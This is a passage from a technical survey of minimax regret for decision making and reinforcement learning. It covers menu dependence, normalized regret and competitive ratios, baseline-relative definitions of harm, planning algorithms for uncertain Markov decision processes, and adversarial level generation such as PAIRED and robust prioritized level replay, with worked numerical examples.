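Savage accepted that Chernoff's example rules out any claim that minimax regret finds the best act. He replied that he knew of nobody who made that claim, and that people used minimax regret as a rule of thumb when they could not say what "best" meant. He thought that a consistent meaning of "best" would practically bring probabilities back in. He also found menu dependence natural in a group. A committee about to buy chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. The same reasoning applies to the two engineers, each sure of a different level. Once D is available, the engineer who is sure of level 1 gives up 2.5 points under C instead of 1.5, and so has a stronger case for A.

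The dependence is also limited. In Puppe and Schlag's axiomatic framework, maximin satisfies the full independence condition, and minimax regret can violate it only when a new policy is uniquely best in some level. D, for example, matters only because it sets the best score in level 1 at 11 points. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this restriction protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes another option look better.

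Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of the independence condition as evidence of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the decision maker can't attach probabilities to. Anderson and Zachary summarize eight axioms by Stoye that together imply minimax regret. One requires that, when each option's result is the same in every scenario, a new option not affect the decision unless it is chosen. Menu dependence can therefore arise only when results depend on the scenario. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's work and describes a version of minimax regret that stays consistent as data arrive but doesn't restore the full independence condition.

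These defences help explain menu dependence, but they don't show that it is harmless. Moving towards A makes sense if D is a real possibility and the designer cares about missed opportunities, but it is hard to justify if D is on the list only because someone happened to think of it.

#### When the menu is a neural network

In reinforcement learning, the menu is often the set of policies that a neural network can represent. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) states its axioms for regret separately for each menu. A fixed network gives only one menu, so minimax regret ranks all its policies in a single order, without inconsistency.

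Changing the network can change the benchmark used to calculate regret. Suppose a small network can represent policies A, B and C, and a larger one can also represent D, perhaps because it can store a special route for level 1. Exact minimax regret training would select C with the small network and A with the larger one, although both networks can represent both policies. C's largest regret would also rise from 1.5 to 2.5 without any change in its behaviour. Regret figures for two networks are therefore not comparable if the benchmark depends on the network.

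Adding capacity to the network does not always change the benchmark. The benchmark only requires the best score in one level at a time, so a fairly small network may already reach the maximum in every level. The designer can also calculate the benchmark without the network, as in a maze, where the shortest route gives the best possible score. Giving the agent a new action, such as jumping over walls, would still change the benchmark.

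### Scale, ranges and ratios

Regret also depends on the units used to score each level. As the previous section showed, multiplying the scores in level 2 by 20 makes B the minimax regret choice. This could happen if the designer counted rewards in cents in one level and in dollars in another.

Normalized regret divides the shortfall by the range of scores in the level:

N(π; θ) = [best(θ) − V(π; θ)] / [best(θ) − worst(θ)].

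Normalized regret is 0 for the best policy in a level and 1 for the worst. With the best and worst scores from the original table, the largest normalized regret is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.4 for C, so the designer chooses C. Multiplying every score in level 2 by 20 doesn't change this choice, because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. Adding a constant to every score in a level has no effect either. According to Marklund and colleagues, a 2025 study by Fluri and colleagues of learned reward functions uses this measure.

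Normalization removes the units, but also real differences in importance between levels. A level where the best and worst policies differ by 0.01 points counts as much as one where they differ by 100. If the 0.01 points really are trivial, an agent trained on normalized regret may give up a large gain elsewhere to avoid losing them. In a level where every policy gets the same score, such as an unsolvable maze, the formula is 0/0, so the designer has to set the regret to zero separately.

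Using the worst score also introduces a new kind of menu dependence. Suppose the designer adds policy E, which scores 2 in level 1 and −10 in level 2. A and C are better in both levels, so adding E doesn't change their ordinary regret. But E increases the range in level 2 from 2 to 12. The largest normalized regret falls from 1 to 0.17 for A and from 0.4 to 0.19 for C, so the choice changes from C to A. Adding E causes the same change under maximin joy, a rule that Puppe and Schlag discuss alongside minimax regret, which measures each policy's gain over the lowest score in the level. The designer can avoid this by calculating the worst score over all possible policies, but that score may come from a deliberately damaging policy that nobody would train.

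Another option is to divide each score by the best score in the level and maximize the lowest ratio. Computer scientists call such a guarantee a competitive ratio. In the original table, the lowest ratios are 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C, so the choice is C. Multiplying all scores in a level by a positive number doesn't change the ratios, but adding a constant does. If the designer adds 100 to every score in level 2, the lowest ratios become 0.98, 0.2 and 0.85, and the choice changes to A. Ratios therefore require a meaningful zero, and they are meaningless when the best score is zero or negative. They suit tasks scored by a physical count, such as parcels delivered, better than tasks with arbitrary bonuses and penalties.

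### The best guaranteed score

Sometimes the agent can never learn enough to reach the best score. For example, a household robot can learn how objects move, but it may be impossible to attach probabilities to what people will do, especially when they react to the robot. For such cases, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses a lower benchmark, the best score the agent could guarantee. The paper sums regret over T rounds, as in online learning.

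An ordinary model gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model gives a convex set of distributions, which they call an imprecise belief. In each round, nature may choose any distribution in the set, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let f(a) be the expected reward of action a under the least favourable distribution in its set. The regret against the model is then the maximum, over all environments that fit the model, of

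T × [max over a of f(a)] − (expected total reward over the T rounds).

Suppose one action earns between 0.4 and 0.9 per round on average, depending on how people behave, and another earns between 0.3 and 1. The benchmark is 0.4 per round, because the first action guarantees that much. If people behave in the most helpful way, an agent that always chooses the first action earns 0.9 per round, which is well above the benchmark, although it would have earned 1 with the other action.

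The benchmark becomes more demanding if the agent can learn more about its environment. The agent starts with a list of models, several of which may be true at once. Suppose that in another model on the list, people always step aside for the robot, which raises the guaranteed reward to 0.9. If people do step aside, an algorithm with low regret against every model must earn at least roughly 0.9 per round. The framework therefore uses regret for what the agent can learn and maximin for the rest.

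Appel and Kosoy chose this benchmark partly because the usual one can be impossible to approach. Earlier work found problems where regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. With the lower benchmark, they prove that total regret over T episodes of H steps, in tasks with S states and A actions, grows at most in proportion to H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to the same factors. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

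The strength of the guarantee depends on the model. If the model includes the possibility that every action earns nothing, the benchmark is zero and every algorithm meets it. Maximin has the same weakness when every policy scores poorly on one level.

### Suboptimal and harmful outcomes

If the best possible score is 10 and the agent scores 5, its regret is 5. Deploying the agent helped if the score would have been 4 without it, but did harm if the score would have been 9. The regret is the same in both cases, which is the core of Marklund and colleagues' objection to using the best score as a reference.

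Their alternative uses two other reference scores. The baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. A result below it is harmful, but the harm may be minor, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To measure how bad the harm is, they add the orthogonal value, V⊥, the expected return of a random sequence of states. The sequence must be independent of the true reward function, which represents what the designer wants, and have the simplest distribution, meaning the one the shortest computer program can describe.

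For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At η = 1, the agent has destroyed all of the baseline's advantage over a world unrelated to human wishes, and at η = 0.5 it has destroyed half. The definition only makes sense when the baseline is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues do not use the worst possible score as the reference because only a malicious agent would aim for it, and they are concerned with agents that cause damage while pursuing something else.

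They calculate both values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. The reward is highest near one randomly placed cell, the good cell, and lowest near another, the bad cell. Past human activity has already brought the state fairly close to the good cell. If nobody deploys the agent, the state moves one step closer to the good cell with probability 0.8 at each time step and otherwise stays in place. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the starting state would be worth about 4.1, and moving closer to the good cell adds about 3.7, so the baseline is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to the two cells is as likely to be near the bad one as near the good one. An average return of 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

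The reward in this grid never exceeds 1 per step, so no policy can have a return above 10. An average regret above 2.2 therefore means that the agent has done worse than no agent. In a task with more room for improvement, an agent with the same regret could do much better than no agent.

The orthogonal value is harder to defend than the baseline. Marklund and colleagues admit that a drop from 7.8 to 0 in the grid is not obviously a catastrophe. Their main argument uses a Minecraft world where a human has spent a long time building a city. They argue that a very short program cannot describe a good city, so a simple distribution would almost certainly produce a world without one, though it would not produce the kind of city the designer hates most either. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has a very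 short description.

#### What regret can still guarantee

Low regret can rule out harm if the designer also knows the baseline. A policy is at least as good as no agent whenever its regret is no larger than the best score minus the baseline. To rule out an η-catastrophic result, its regret must be smaller than

(best score − V∅) + η(V∅ − V⊥).

Normalized regret can hide the problem. Suppose the best score is 10, the baseline 8, the orthogonal value 0 and the worst possible score −90. An agent that scores 0 has a normalized regret of only 0.1, although it has lost the baseline's entire 8-point advantage over the orthogonal value.

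The choice of benchmark can also lead to a more harmful policy. In the next table, the baseline is 10 in level 1 and 9 in level 2.

| Policy | Score in level 1 | Score in level 2 | Largest regret | Largest shortfall from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 10 | 30 | **−1** |
| Q | 90 | −10 | **20** | 19 |
| R | 100 | −40 | 50 | 49 |

P improves on the baseline in both levels, but minimax regret selects Q, which scores 19 points below the baseline in level 2. P's largest regret is a missed gain of 30 points in level 1, while Q's is a shortfall of only 20 points in level 2, even though 19 of those 20 points are actual harm. If avoiding harm comes first, the designer should exclude policies that fall below the baseline in any level, then minimize regret among the rest.

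A weakness of Marklund and colleagues' definition is that it averages over the designer's uncertainty, so high scores in most levels can offset failures in a few. Suppose the baseline is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0 in every level. An agent that scores 9 in 95% of levels and 0 in the other 5% averages 8.55, which is above the baseline, so the definition does not count its performance as harmful. Its regret in the levels where it scores 0 is at least 7.8, so a limit on worst-case regret could rule out this agent. Averaging also requires a probability for each level.

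In the mazes that Dennis and colleagues used, the lowest possible score is 0, which is also the score without an agent. A policy can be suboptimal there by failing to reach the goal, but it can't be harmful in the sense of doing worse than no agent. Low regret in these mazes is therefore evidence that a policy is competent, but not that it avoids harm.

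## Computing minimax regret policies when the model is uncertain

The earlier tables listed a few policies with their scores, but real tasks have far too many policies to list. A task with only 10 states and 5 actions has almost 10 million policies that assign one action to each state, and infinitely many that randomize. Researchers have studied how to find the minimax regret policy in tasks small enough to write down in full, where a computer can calculate V(π; θ) exactly instead of estimating it from episodes.

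### Uncertain Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of such a task. It consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that this action leads to state s′. In an uncertain MDP, the designer knows the states and actions, but only a set of possible values for the rewards, the transition probabilities or both. Each complete choice of values from this set is one level θ.

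The uncertainties are independent if the numbers for one state and action put no restriction on the numbers anywhere else. Maximin is then fairly easy to solve by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

W(s) = max over a of min over (r, T) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) W(s′)].

The inner minimum covers only the values allowed for a given state and action. Those values don't restrict the choices for other states and actions, so the planner can find the worst case for each pair separately. If only the rewards are uncertain and each lies in its own interval, the planner can set every reward to its lower limit and solve an ordinary MDP.

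Regret doesn't split up this way, because the benchmark is the best policy for the whole level. Suppose an agent can take 5 points and stop, or enter a room. In the room it can take 4 points or open a box that holds either 0 or 10. A policy that enters and takes the 4 has a regret of 6 if the box holds 10. If the box is empty, its regret is 1, because stopping would have earned 5. Its maximum regret is therefore 6.

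A planner that treats the two decisions separately gets a different answer. The choice in the room loses at most 6, when the box holds 10, and the choice to enter loses at most 1, when the box is empty. The planner adds these to get a total loss of 7, which is impossible because the box can't be both full and empty. The task has only one unknown number, so the uncertainties are trivially independent, but the contents of the box still affect the benchmark for the decision at the door.

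### When only the rewards are uncertain

A designer can estimate transition probabilities by watching a system run, but rewards depend on what a particular user wants, which people find hard to quantify exactly. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) therefore assumes that the transitions are known and the rewards are uncertain. The possible rewards are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, such as "this reward is between 2 and 7".

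The method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The policy's value is then the sum of r(s, a)f(s, a) over all states and actions, or r·f for short. A policy can produce f exactly when f is non-negative and satisfies a linear equation for each state, which requires the state's total over all actions to equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected discounted number of transitions into it. We can therefore choose f instead of choosing a policy directly, then divide f(s, a) by the total for state s to get the probability of each action.

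The minimax regret problem is now to make δ as small as possible, subject to

r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every possible reward function r and every rival policy g.

This is a linear program, meaning that the goal and all the constraints are linear, but it has infinitely many constraints. Only the corners of the set of rewards matter, together with the best rival policy at each corner. Even so, 50 rewards that each lie in a separate interval give 2⁵⁰ corners, more than a quadrillion. Regan and Boutilier avoid listing them by generating constraints as needed:

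1. Solve the program with the constraints found so far, which gives a policy f and a value δ.
2. Find the reward function and rival policy that give f its largest regret.
3. If that regret equals δ, stop. Otherwise, add the new constraint and return to step 1.

Suppose the two levels in the original table of policies A, B and C differ only in their rewards. If the program starts with level 1 alone, it selects A, and δ is 0. Step 2 then finds that A has a regret of 2 in level 2. With both levels included, the program selects the mixture of A and C that has a regret of 1.11 in each level, and step 2 finds no higher regret. In every round, no policy can have a maximum regret below δ, and step 2 gives the current policy's maximum regret. A designer who stops early therefore knows how far from optimal the policy might be. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions,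 the gap between δ and the regret from step 2 shrank quickly in the early rounds.

#### Why the exact solution is slow

Step 2 takes most of the time, because it multiplies two unknowns, the rewards and the rival policy. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each state-action pair has one such variable, which is 1 if the rival policy takes that action in that state and 0 if not. Exact solutions were feasible only for small MDPs. A faster version lets these variables be fractions, and its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. However, it can miss the worst reward function, so the regret it reports may be too low.

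Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing a minimax regret policy for an uncertain MDP is NP-hard, so a better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. By comparison, the method Regan and Boutilier used for maximin with uncertain rewards needs only a pair of linear programs.

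Some special cases of the regret problem are still easy. For example, if the set of rewards has few corners, a single linear program can include them all. Xu and Mannor found an efficient way to minimize a weighted sum of the mean and variance of regret, but their method requires probabilities for the levels.

#### Choosing which question to ask

Regan and Boutilier wanted the minimax regret policy mainly to help decide what to ask a user. Their questions have the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval for r(s, a), so either answer halves the interval. Users don't have to name a number, because the designer can rephrase the question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

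A simple strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. The regret-based strategy is to multiply each interval's width by how often the current policy or its worst-case rival takes the action that earns that reward, then ask about the reward with the largest product. For example, an interval of width 10 and an action frequency of 0.1 give a product of 1, while a width of 2 and a frequency of 3 give 6. The regret-based strategy selects the second reward, despite its narrower interval, because it has more effect on the policy.

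In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, the regret-based strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 but needed the rest to prove it. At the end, the intervals bounding the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width, but most of this remaining uncertainty was about rewards that hardly affected the decision. Asking about the widest interval instead reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

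The team also simulated a computing system that divides three units of resources between two servers, where answering each question requires a computationally intensive simulation. With the regret-based strategy, the questions covered about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, and regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. With a similar strategy based on maximin, the questions covered about 68%. Except early on, the regret-based questions even led to higher worst-case scores than the maximin questions, because they removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

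The simulated users in these experiments always answered correctly. Real users make mistakes, and one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward function. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

### When the transitions are uncertain too

If the transition probabilities vary between levels, the same policy visits states with different frequencies in each level, so a single f no longer describes it and the linear program above doesn't apply. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) extended regret planning to such cases by sampling a finite list of complete models, which preserves any dependence between the numbers within each model.

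One of their methods uses a mixed-integer program for the whole task to find the best policy that assigns one fixed action to each state, but it becomes slow as the task grows. They also proposed a substitute for regret that takes less computation, called cumulative expected myopic regret. It adds up, over the steps of the task, the difference between the immediate cost of the chosen action and the lowest immediate cost available in that state.

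Myopic regret, which compares each action's immediate cost with the lowest immediate cost available, can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose an agent must reach a goal at the lowest total cost. A path costs 1 to enter but leads into a swamp that costs 10 to cross. A bridge costs 3 to enter, and the remaining road costs 1. The totals are 11 and 4, so the path has a regret of 7 and the bridge has none. But the path has a myopic regret of 0, because its first step has the lowest cost and the swamp offers no alternatives. The bridge has a myopic regret of 2, so minimizing myopic regret selects the path.

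### A Bellman equation for regret

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, correct this by including the future in each comparison. They also use costs, so regret is a policy's expected cost minus the lowest possible expected cost. For a single known model, let C(s, a) be the expected immediate cost and V\*(s) the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. The loss from one action is

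gap(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′) − V\*(s).

This is the extra cost of taking action a now and behaving optimally afterwards. The regret of a policy then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value at one state through the values at the next:

reg(s, π) = Σ π(s, a) [gap(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) reg(s′, π)].

The outer sum is over actions, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a, and regret is zero at the goal. The proof expands the equation step by step. Each V\*(s′) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so every term cancels except V\* at the start. This leaves the policy's total cost minus the lowest possible cost, provided the policy is certain to reach the goal. In the swamp example, V\* at the start is 4 and entering the path leads to a total of 11, so the gap is 7, as it should be.

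#### The game against an adversary

With several possible models, the planner treats the task as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an adversary responds by choosing the model that applies for that step. The algorithm first solves each model separately to get its V\*. It then sets the regret of every state to zero and repeatedly updates it to

min over a of max over models q of [gap_q(s, a) + Σ T_q(s, a, s′) reg(s′)],

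where gap_q and T_q are the gap and transition probabilities in model q. It stops when the values barely change.

Rigter's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), withdraws an earlier claim by Rigter and colleagues that this method gives the exact minimax regret policy when uncertainties are independent. They had argued that an independent set contains every combination of numbers, so an adversary gains nothing by picking again at each step instead of picking a complete model at the start. That argument works for expected cost but fails for regret, because the gap at the current state uses V\* from the model chosen for that step, while the adversary may choose a different model for the later states that V\* describes.

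In the box example, the algorithm mistakenly adds a loss of 1 at the door, calculated with an empty box, to a loss of 6 in the room, calculated with a full one. It returns 7, but the true answer is 6. The method therefore gives an upper limit on regret even when uncertainties are independent. Rigter also cites a 2016 proof by Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow that finding the largest regret of even a single given policy is NP-hard in this case, so a fast exact method is unlikely.

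#### Planning several steps at a time

Dependent uncertainties add a further problem. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and must choose its doors in advance. In one level, both right doors carry a penalty of 1 and both left doors carry none. In the other level, the penalties are reversed. Going left and then right incurs a penalty of 1 in either level, so its regret is 1. Going left twice has a maximum regret of 2. But an adversary that can switch levels between rooms can impose a penalty of 1 in each room whatever the agent does. Both plans then seem to have a regret of 2, which hides the benefit of hedging.

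Rigter and colleagues reduce this error by making the adversary keep the same model for n steps. The agent chooses a short plan, called an option, for those n steps, and the planner treats the whole option as one action. With n = 2, the two plans in the example get their correct regrets of 1 and 2. As n grows without limit, the game approaches the original minimax regret problem.

Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the upper limit on the best achievable regret if each option can use everything the agent has seen since the option began. To save computation, the algorithm uses options that depend only on the current state and the number of steps taken. The guarantee still holds when n increases from 1 to any larger number, but not from 2 to 4, because the second of two two-step options can depend on the state where it began, while a four-step option cannot use that state at its last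 step.

For n = 1, the paper limits how far the calculated worst-case regret of a policy can exceed the true one. The limit is

(δ_C + 2δ_V + 2δ_T C_max H)H,

where H is the greatest expected number of steps to the goal and C_max is the highest expected cost of a step. The other terms measure how much the models differ in their costs (δ_C), lowest total costs (δ_V) and transition probabilities (δ_T). The limit is zero if the models are identical, but it grows with H². If H is 20, C_max is 1 and δ_T is 0.1, it is at least 80, even though the policy's expected cost can't exceed 20. For long tasks, this guarantee says little.

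### Results on three planning problems

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on problems with dependent uncertainties:

- **Medical treatment.** A patient's health has 20 possible levels, and a doctor chooses among three treatments over a week. Each model represents a patient who responds differently.
- **Disaster rescue.** An agent crosses a grid where it knows only the general areas that contain swamps and obstacles.
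- **Underwater glider.** A vehicle crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day. The 12 models use hourly forecasts of ocean currents.

The next table gives each method's largest regret across the models used for planning, divided by that of the worst method on the same problem. Lower is better, and 0.5 means half the regret of the worst method tested, so these figures are not comparable with the normalized regret defined earlier. The medical results are averages over 250 random problems, and the others are averages over 25 problems of each size.

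| Method | Medical | Rescue | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, n = 1 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.590 |
| Regret, n = 2 | 0.538 | 0.340 | 0.537 |
| Regret, n = 3 | **0.497** | **0.297** | **0.504** |
| Regret, n = 1, randomized | 0.529 | 0.353 | 0.557 |
| Myopic regret, n = 1 | 0.906 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| Myopic regret, n = 3 | 0.880 | 0.521 | 0.696 |
| Three simpler methods | 0.557–0.641 | 0.578–0.661 | 0.566–0.681 |

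With n = 1 and no randomization, the regret method is no better overall than three simpler methods: maximin planning, planning for the average of the models, and solving each model separately and keeping the solution with the lowest worst-case regret. It clearly beats them once it looks several steps ahead or randomizes, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from representing dependence and hedging properly. Myopic regret with n = 1 does worse than all three in every domain, even though it is meant to approximate regret.

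The mixed-integer program for the whole task also produced good policies, but it was slow and did not solve the medical problems within 600 seconds. On the problems that both methods solved, the regret method with larger n achieved lower regret. It can do this because its options can change their actions over time, while the mixed-integer program must assign one fixed action to each state.

Rigter and colleagues then tested the policies on 100 new models per problem. The n = 3 version scored 0.625 in the medical problems, 0.348 in rescue and 0.652 in the glider problems (lower is better). The best simpler method scored 0.688 in the glider problems, but the difference was not statistically clear (p = 0.09). In the medical problems, the randomized one-step version did better than n = 3, with 0.574, so looking further ahead within the sampled models does not always give the best results on new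 ones.

### What limits the methods to small problems

Computation time rises quickly as options get longer. In the medical problems, the average rose from 5 seconds with n = 1 to 21 with n = 2 and 78 with n = 3. For each state, the algorithm must repeatedly solve a mixed-integer program whose size grows in proportion to n·kⁿ, where k is the number of states that can follow a given state. If k is 3, the program is 27 times larger with n = 3 than with n = 1, and the solution time can grow exponentially with that size. The planner must also store and update a value for every state, although the number of states is not in the exponent. The medical task has only 140 combinations of health and day.

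The list of models is another limit. Rigter and colleagues used 12 or 15 models per problem. A guarantee about those models doesn't cover a patient or an ocean current unlike any of them. Adding models to the list makes every program larger.

Theoretical bounds can help judge a policy without solving the whole problem. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) derives bounds on the minimax regret for a class of MDPs. By duality, with a finite list of levels and randomized policies, the smallest worst-case regret equals the lowest average regret under the least favourable level probabilities. The lowest average regret under any set of probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the smallest worst-case regret. For policies A, B and C, a probability of 4/9 for level 1 gives a lower bound of 1.11. The mixture of A and C attains this bound,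 so it is optimal.

For larger tasks, Rigter suggests using reinforcement learning to estimate the best achievable values for many settings of an unknown quantity, such as the friction between a robot and the floor. One neural network could take the setting as an input, which would avoid training a separate network for each. A second stage would train the final policy using the gaps as penalties. Rigter does not test this proposal in the thesis, and it would still allow the adversary to change the friction at every step.

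## Training against an adversary that looks for high regret

Exact planning needs a task small enough to write down in full. For larger tasks, researchers train the agent, a neural network, from episodes and let an adversary choose the levels. The adversary is a separate part of the training program, and its reward is the agent's regret. The agent still tries to score as highly as possible in the levels it gets. If training settles at a point where neither side can do better by changing on its own, the agent has a minimax regret policy. However, training may never settle, because each side keeps reacting to changes in the other.

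### The regret game

The agent picks a policy π, and the adversary picks a probability q(θ) for each level θ. The agent's average regret is the sum of q(θ)G(π; θ) over all levels. The adversary gains this amount and the agent loses it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

The agent's policy in an equilibrium is a minimax regret policy. Let q be the adversary's distribution over levels, and let v be the agent's average regret under q. The adversary can't increase the average regret by switching to any single level, so the agent's regret is at most v in every level. The agent can't reduce its average regret by switching policies, so every other policy has an average regret of at least v under q, and therefore a regret of at least v in some level. No policy can therefore have a smaller maximum regret than the agent's.

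The agent doesn't need to know its regret for this to work. While q is fixed, the policy with the highest average score also has the lowest average regret, so the agent can be an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. Regret affects the agent only through the levels it sees. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis et al., 2021) defines the game this way, with return as the agent's payoff and regret as the adversary's.

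In the original table of policies A, B and C, no single policy gives an equilibrium. If the agent follows A, the adversary picks level 2, where B scores best. If the agent follows B or C, the adversary picks level 1, where A scores best. The agent therefore must use the mixture of A and C described earlier. If it follows A in a fraction x of its episodes, its regret is 1.5(1 − x) in level 1 and 0.8 + 1.2x in level 2. Both equal 10/9, or about 1.11, when x = 7/27.

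The adversary must in turn make the agent indifferent between A and C. A and C have equal average scores at the threshold found earlier, where level 1 has probability 4/9 and level 2 has probability 5/9.

| Policy | Regret in level 1 | Regret in level 2 | Average regret | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1.11 | 4.44 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 3.56 | 2.00 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 4.44 |

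A and C tie for the highest average score and the lowest average regret, so maximizing score doesn't determine how the agent divides its episodes between them. Only the adversary's reaction keeps A's share at 7/27. If the agent followed A half the time, its regret would be 0.75 in level 1 and 1.4 in level 2. The adversary would then shift some probability to level 2, which would make C the better policy.

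This correction works if the shifts are small. If each player always jumps to its best reply, the agent alternates between A and B forever and never tries C. An even mix of A and B has a regret of 4 in level 1, far above 1.11. So two players who always respond perfectly to each other may never reach an equilibrium, even when one exists.

### PAIRED

The adversary in this game needs to know the agent's regret, and that requires the best achievable score. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, uses a second agent as the benchmark. The agent that the designer wants to train is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. A third network, the generator, builds the levels. In the maze experiments, one round of training goes as follows:

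1. The generator places the start, the goal and up to 50 walls on an empty grid.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the maze.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

In step 4, the protagonist can also train on the ordinary maze score, because subtracting the antagonist's return doesn't change which policy is best in a given maze.

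Dennis and colleagues argue that the generator should start with easy mazes and move on to harder ones. The maze reward includes a speed bonus, so an antagonist that takes the shortest route scores more in an easy maze with a short route than in a harder one with a long route. If the protagonist fails in both, the easier maze has the higher regret, so the generator gets more reward from it. Once the protagonist can solve the easier maze, only the harder one still gives the generator a reward.

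#### Why the generator and antagonist must cooperate

According to the theorem behind PAIRED, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if all three networks are in equilibrium and the generator and antagonist are jointly a best response to the protagonist. Equilibrium alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both follow B, and the generator always produces level 2. Neither agent can score more than 2 there, and the generator can't gain by switching to level 1, because both agents would score the same there too. No network can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the estimated regret is zero. But the protagonist's true regret in level 1 is 8. To reveal it, the generator would have to switch to level 1 and the antagonist to policy A at the same time.

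Without this cooperation, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the antagonist is. They also tried two versions in which the role of antagonist passes to whichever agent is doing best, so no fixed antagonist can learn to work with the generator. Both versions trained on simpler mazes than PAIRED and transferred less well, though they still beat the methods that don't use regret. These results are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that the antagonist and generator in PAIRED cooperate as the theorem requires.

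#### Mazes and a hopping robot

The comparison methods were domain randomization and a minimax adversary, which gets a higher reward when the protagonist scores less. During training, the routes that PAIRED's agents could solve kept getting longer, while those of the other agents stayed short. The researchers then tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In a labyrinth, PAIRED's agents reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for the minimax adversary and none for domain randomization. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others never did. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten for each of five training runs.

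When the generator went through the grid tile by tile instead of choosing where to put the next object, the average solved route fell from about 15 steps to about 2. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents then score 0, so the generator gets no signal about how to improve.

The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while an adversary pushed on its joints. The adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training rounds. At full strength, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary left the task solvable, and its agents performed better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and the ground's friction after training.

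### Robust prioritized level replay

A generator that learns by reinforcement learning reacts slowly to changes in the agent. An earlier method, prioritized level replay, has no such generator. It draws levels at random, stores those that look most useful and trains on them again. Jiang and colleagues turned this into an approximation of the regret game by ranking the stored levels by estimated regret and changing which episodes the agent learns from. Their robust version repeats these steps:

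1. Decide at random whether to draw a new level or replay a stored one.
2. If the level is new, let the agent play it without learning from it. Estimate the agent's regret, and store the level if the estimate is high enough.
3. If the level comes from the store, let the agent play it, update the policy to increase its return, and estimate the regret again.

The robust version discards everything the agent could have learned from new levels, whereas the original method learned from them too. Jiang and colleagues treat the original as a game with two adversaries, one that picks high-regret levels with probability p and one that picks at random the rest of the time. If all scores lie within a range of width R, the agent's largest regret in equilibrium is at most 2R(1 − p) above the minimum. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its text makes the meaning clear.) For scores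 between 0 and 1, this margin is 0.1 if 95% of the training levels are picked for high regret. If only half are, the margin is 1, which guarantees nothing. The margin is zero only when p is 1, which is why the robust version learns only from stored levels.

Random levels can increase the agent's largest regret in the table of A, B and C. If the two levels are equally likely among the random ones, and random levels make up half of training, the adversary can still bring level 1's share to 4/9 by choosing it about 39% of the time. If random levels make up nine tenths of training, level 1's share is at least 45% whatever the adversary does. A then always has the highest average score, and the agent's largest regret is 2.

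A store of levels may also help with cycling, since the agent trains on levels that were hard for earlier versions of itself as well as for the current one. Jiang and colleagues compare this to fictitious self-play, in which a player learns against its opponent's past strategies. In the table, an agent would find C if level 1 made up between 11% and 44% of its training mixture, but it never tries C if it reacts only to the newest level.

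#### Mazes and racing tracks

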